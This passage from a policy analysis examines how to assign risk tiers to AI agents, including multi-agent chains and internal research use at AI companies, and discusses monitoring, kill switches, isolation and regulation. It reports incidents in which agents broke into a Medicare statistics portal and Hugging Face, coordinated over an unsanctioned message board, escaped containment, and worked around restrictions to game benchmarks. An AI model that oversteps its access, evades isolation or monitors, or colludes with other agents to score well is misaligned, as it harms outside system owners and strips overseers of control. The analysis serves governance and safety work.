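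The risk also depends on who uses an agent. ServiceNow's ticket sorter became dangerous when an administrator ran it, because it then had an administrator's permissions. This is much like a domain administrator logging on to the receptionist's computer. Microsoft recommends separate accounts for people who manage both the identity system and ordinary servers. Administrators could similarly use an ordinary account for everyday agents, which would take little effort and limit what a hijacked agent could reach.

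Protecting credentials doesn't help when a weak agent can cause harm without them. In the invoice fraud, the bank login never leaves the expenses agent. The clean source principle in Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* is a better guide here. It requires anything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as that system. The invoice reader partly controls the payments because it supplies the account numbers, so it should meet the same standard as the expenses agent. Microsoft acknowledges that the principle quickly becomes complicated in practice because most large companies have thousands of control relationships, some of them circular.

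### ARC's inheritance rule

Liu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy in ARC, which gives a multi-agent system the highest tier among its members, so all four agents in the invoice chain would go in the highest tier. That is right for the invoice reader but excessive for the cash forecaster, which has no influence over payments. They justify the rule by saying that a high-risk agent can affect low-risk ones, whereas in the invoice fraud a low-risk agent affects a high-risk one. The rule covers both cases only because it applies regardless of which agent affects which.

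Liu and colleagues plan to extend the framework to cover multi-agent systems more fully. For now, a company has to decide where one system ends and another begins. If every connection counts, the inheritance rule could put almost every agent in the highest tier. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory, 16 of the 17 agents are connected, directly or through others, so the rule would put all 16 in that tier, although only four belong there by their weighted scores. An agent that updates a status dashboard could then need the same third-party validation as one that executes trades.

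The effect could be just as strong in a large company. If agents have c connections each on average, placed at random, the share S that ends up in one large connected group satisfies:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

With two connections each, S is about 80%, and with three it is about 94%. In a company with 10,000 agents, a single payment agent in that group would put about 8,000 agents in the highest tier in the first case and 9,400 in the second. Real connections aren't random, and agents probably cluster by department, so the true share could be lower. But a few widely used agents or folders could connect the clusters. The company would then have to either review thousands of harmless agents or weaken the highest tier's controls enough to apply them to that many agents. Makers would also have a reason to hide connections.

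The clean source principle suggests the narrower rule that an agent's tier must be at least as high as that of any agent downstream of it.

| Agents in the highest tier | Each agent judged alone | ARC's inheritance rule | Clean source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj's 17 agents | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| The invoice chain of four agents | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The narrower rule changes nothing in the 17-agent inventory, because no arrow there runs from a lower tier to a higher one. In the invoice chain, it moves the invoice reader and the order matcher to a higher tier but doesn't change the cash forecaster's tier. However, it requires a complete set of arrows, including those for requests and shared files, while ARC's rule only requires knowing which agents are connected.

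A company can also weaken the connection between two agents instead of moving the low-tier one to a higher tier. If the expenses agent takes bank accounts and amounts only from the company's own records, the invoice reader has much less control over payments and might reasonably stay in the lowest tier.

Such repairs are possible because one organization runs the whole chain. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance and contrast it with arrangements in which several organizations' agents interact. If suppliers started sending invoices through their own agents, the company couldn't test those agents or assign them a tier, so it would have to treat whatever they sent like email from a stranger.

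## Research, staff and public use inside AI companies

AI companies are the hardest test of sorting agents by audience, because their strongest models start with the fewest users. A developer usually trains and tests a new model in research, then lets its staff use it for daily work, then releases it to customers. If safeguards grew only with the audience, they would be weakest when the model was newest and least understood. A research agent can have very few users but a large blast radius, like the engineer's coding agent that can reach a live database.

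Some of the older rules did follow that order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, required safeguards before deployment for models that reached its High capability threshold, but required them during development only for models that reached the next threshold, Critical. Outside testing could also come late. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported finishing some of its external tests, including those for cyberattacks, before broad internal use, while another reported finishing its external tests afterwards.

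OpenAI monitored much of the internal use of its models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it focused on staff use of its frontier (most advanced) models and on those models' main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model had tools. The two most serious incidents it has disclosed from mid-2026 both happened during training or testing, with no customers involved.

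### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament, describes the agent's task as research into medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

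OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in internal training and evaluation, so it belongs to the research stage rather than to employees' ordinary work. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Its assignment sounds harmless, and a registration form that covered only purpose would probably have put the agent in the lowest tier.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he knew at that stage of no access to personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

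OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach is harder to excuse than the damage. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. For most of that time, Services Australia had no warning of a flaw that someone malicious might also have found.

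The Australian government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament and described new internal safeguards, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so the company could test the full extent of their hacking ability.

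The model that did most of this was an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A company that applied its strongest controls only at release would never have applied them to this model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the AI safety organization Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. At least one agent decided not to take part, according to an extract from the report that a reader quoted online.

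The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and an outside company had to deal with the consequences.

METR's evidence is limited because its three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and OpenAI could redact their post (METR, republished by beSpacific, 2026). The investigators say that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI has since started a pilot in which staff from METR and three other organizations will assess its models and safeguards on site (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

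According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped isolation to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

In both cases, counting users would have given OpenAI little warning. For research, it would be better to count the agents running at once and the outside systems they could reach if their isolation failed.

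### Two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume separately. It also paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI's new monitoring covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

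Some restrictions were even tighter for Astra, a model then in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability and had paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company acted on the model's capabilities before the model had any public users, as its framework required for the Critical threshold.

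These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research agent working on a training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

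OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. Detection had improved greatly since the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took almost two months to document, but the company was slow to stop the agent in September.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a more complete arrangement. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each move between stages requires a review of both the model and its safeguards.

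| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, and automated training and tests | An isolated environment, with no live internet in frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees doing ordinary work | The internet, company Slack, source code and internal systems | Tests of the model's behavior, automated filters and monitoring |
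| Public use | Customers | A much wider range of tasks and environments | Further tests of behavior, automated filters and investigation of misuse |

Isolation is strictest in research, the stage with the smallest audience. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons. Models in research may not have finished their safety training. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than public use, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training runs also involve huge numbers of actions that no person examines individually.

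OpenAI treats giving staff access to a new model as a major increase in danger, even though customers still can't use it. An agent that could previously damage a test environment may now be able to alter company source code or leak company messages. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model evades safety restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. One test replays employees' past coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. Employees who use Codex must generally keep its automated reviewer on, and OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do for staff.

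Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. After release, it looks for misuse across accounts, since a request may appear harmless until an investigator sees what the same person asked elsewhere.

The arrangement also includes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can halt training or withhold a release. But a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently when it has more time or different tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

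The reviews aren't independent of the company either. The 2025 framework describes the Safety Advisory Group as a group of OpenAI leaders whose recommendations senior management can reject, with oversight from a board committee. This is better than letting the team that built a model approve it, but everyone involved still belongs to the organization that wants to use the model.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that now stops research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself fails. Because it works where the models run, researchers don't need to build a stop button into each program. In September, such a system could have cut much of the two and a half hours if someone had given the order promptly.

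A halt that takes thirty-five seconds would still have been too slow to save the PocketOS database. That time also starts only once someone has noticed the problem and decided to act, although OpenAI now also stops a research job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A fast halt is more useful against an attack that lasts days, like the one on Hugging Face.

OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These results show why OpenAI shouldn't rely on one barrier.

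### The case for fewer restrictions in research

Researchers have good reasons to study models with fewer restrictions. If a model refuses every request to attack a computer, its developer can't find out how dangerous it would be if someone removed the refusals. Safety training can also hide the behavior researchers most need to see.

A small, trained staff may also catch faults that standard tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods, which a limited group used under monitoring. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to make one. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but competitors had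 already seen and used the model's method.

OpenAI paused staff access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. If it had released the model based on its original tests, customers would have found the same failures.

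OpenAI also replayed some of the earlier failures and judged that everything the new safeguards missed was low-severity. One of those misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. The low-severity rating seems too lenient, since the model did not stop the command itself.

This is a fair argument for a period of limited staff use, but a weaker one for loosely supervised research, where a small audience can mean that hardly anyone is monitoring the agents. A few employees can follow a few agents, but not 1,200 agents or billions of training and evaluation runs. Spending one minute on each of a billion runs would take one person about 1,900 years without a break.

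Researchers can also remove a model's refusals without giving it access to anything outside the test environment. For example, a hacking test could let the model attack anything in an isolated copy of a network, with several barriers to keep it from getting out. OpenAI has moved in this direction by building offline environments for training. However, tests on a copy of the internet may not show how a model will behave on the real one. That may be acceptable in early research, with carefully limited staff use as the first test under real conditions.

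### Other developers and the law

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also recognized that internal use can be dangerous. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the safety case reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It had previously required them only before external launches. A model could still do damage in a small experiment, before large-scale use triggers a review.

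Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or escape its control. The company considered use by its own staff as well as by customers, and rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. Publishing the report lets outsiders criticize the reasoning.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers some duties that apply before they release a model. A company that trains frontier models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It doesn't have to publish a report on a particular model until it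 releases that model.

The law counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under that category, but the Medicare breach probably wouldn't.

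The EU AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market. A recital to the Act leaves out models that a developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, starts earlier for the most capable models. Signatories agree to protect unreleased models from theft and to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points in development, such as when more people gain access. They must complete the full risk assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release.

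OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under these rules. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, partly because that framework doesn't depend on how much computing was used to train a model and can go beyond what the law requires.

Even if the Medicare breach had met California's definition, the law would have required a report to California, not to Services Australia. OpenAI's own policy is to investigate any failure of its safeguards, harmful or not, and to disclose it when possible and appropriate. A fixed deadline for warning the owner of an affected system would have been more useful to Services Australia, because it could then have started looking for the flaw in August.
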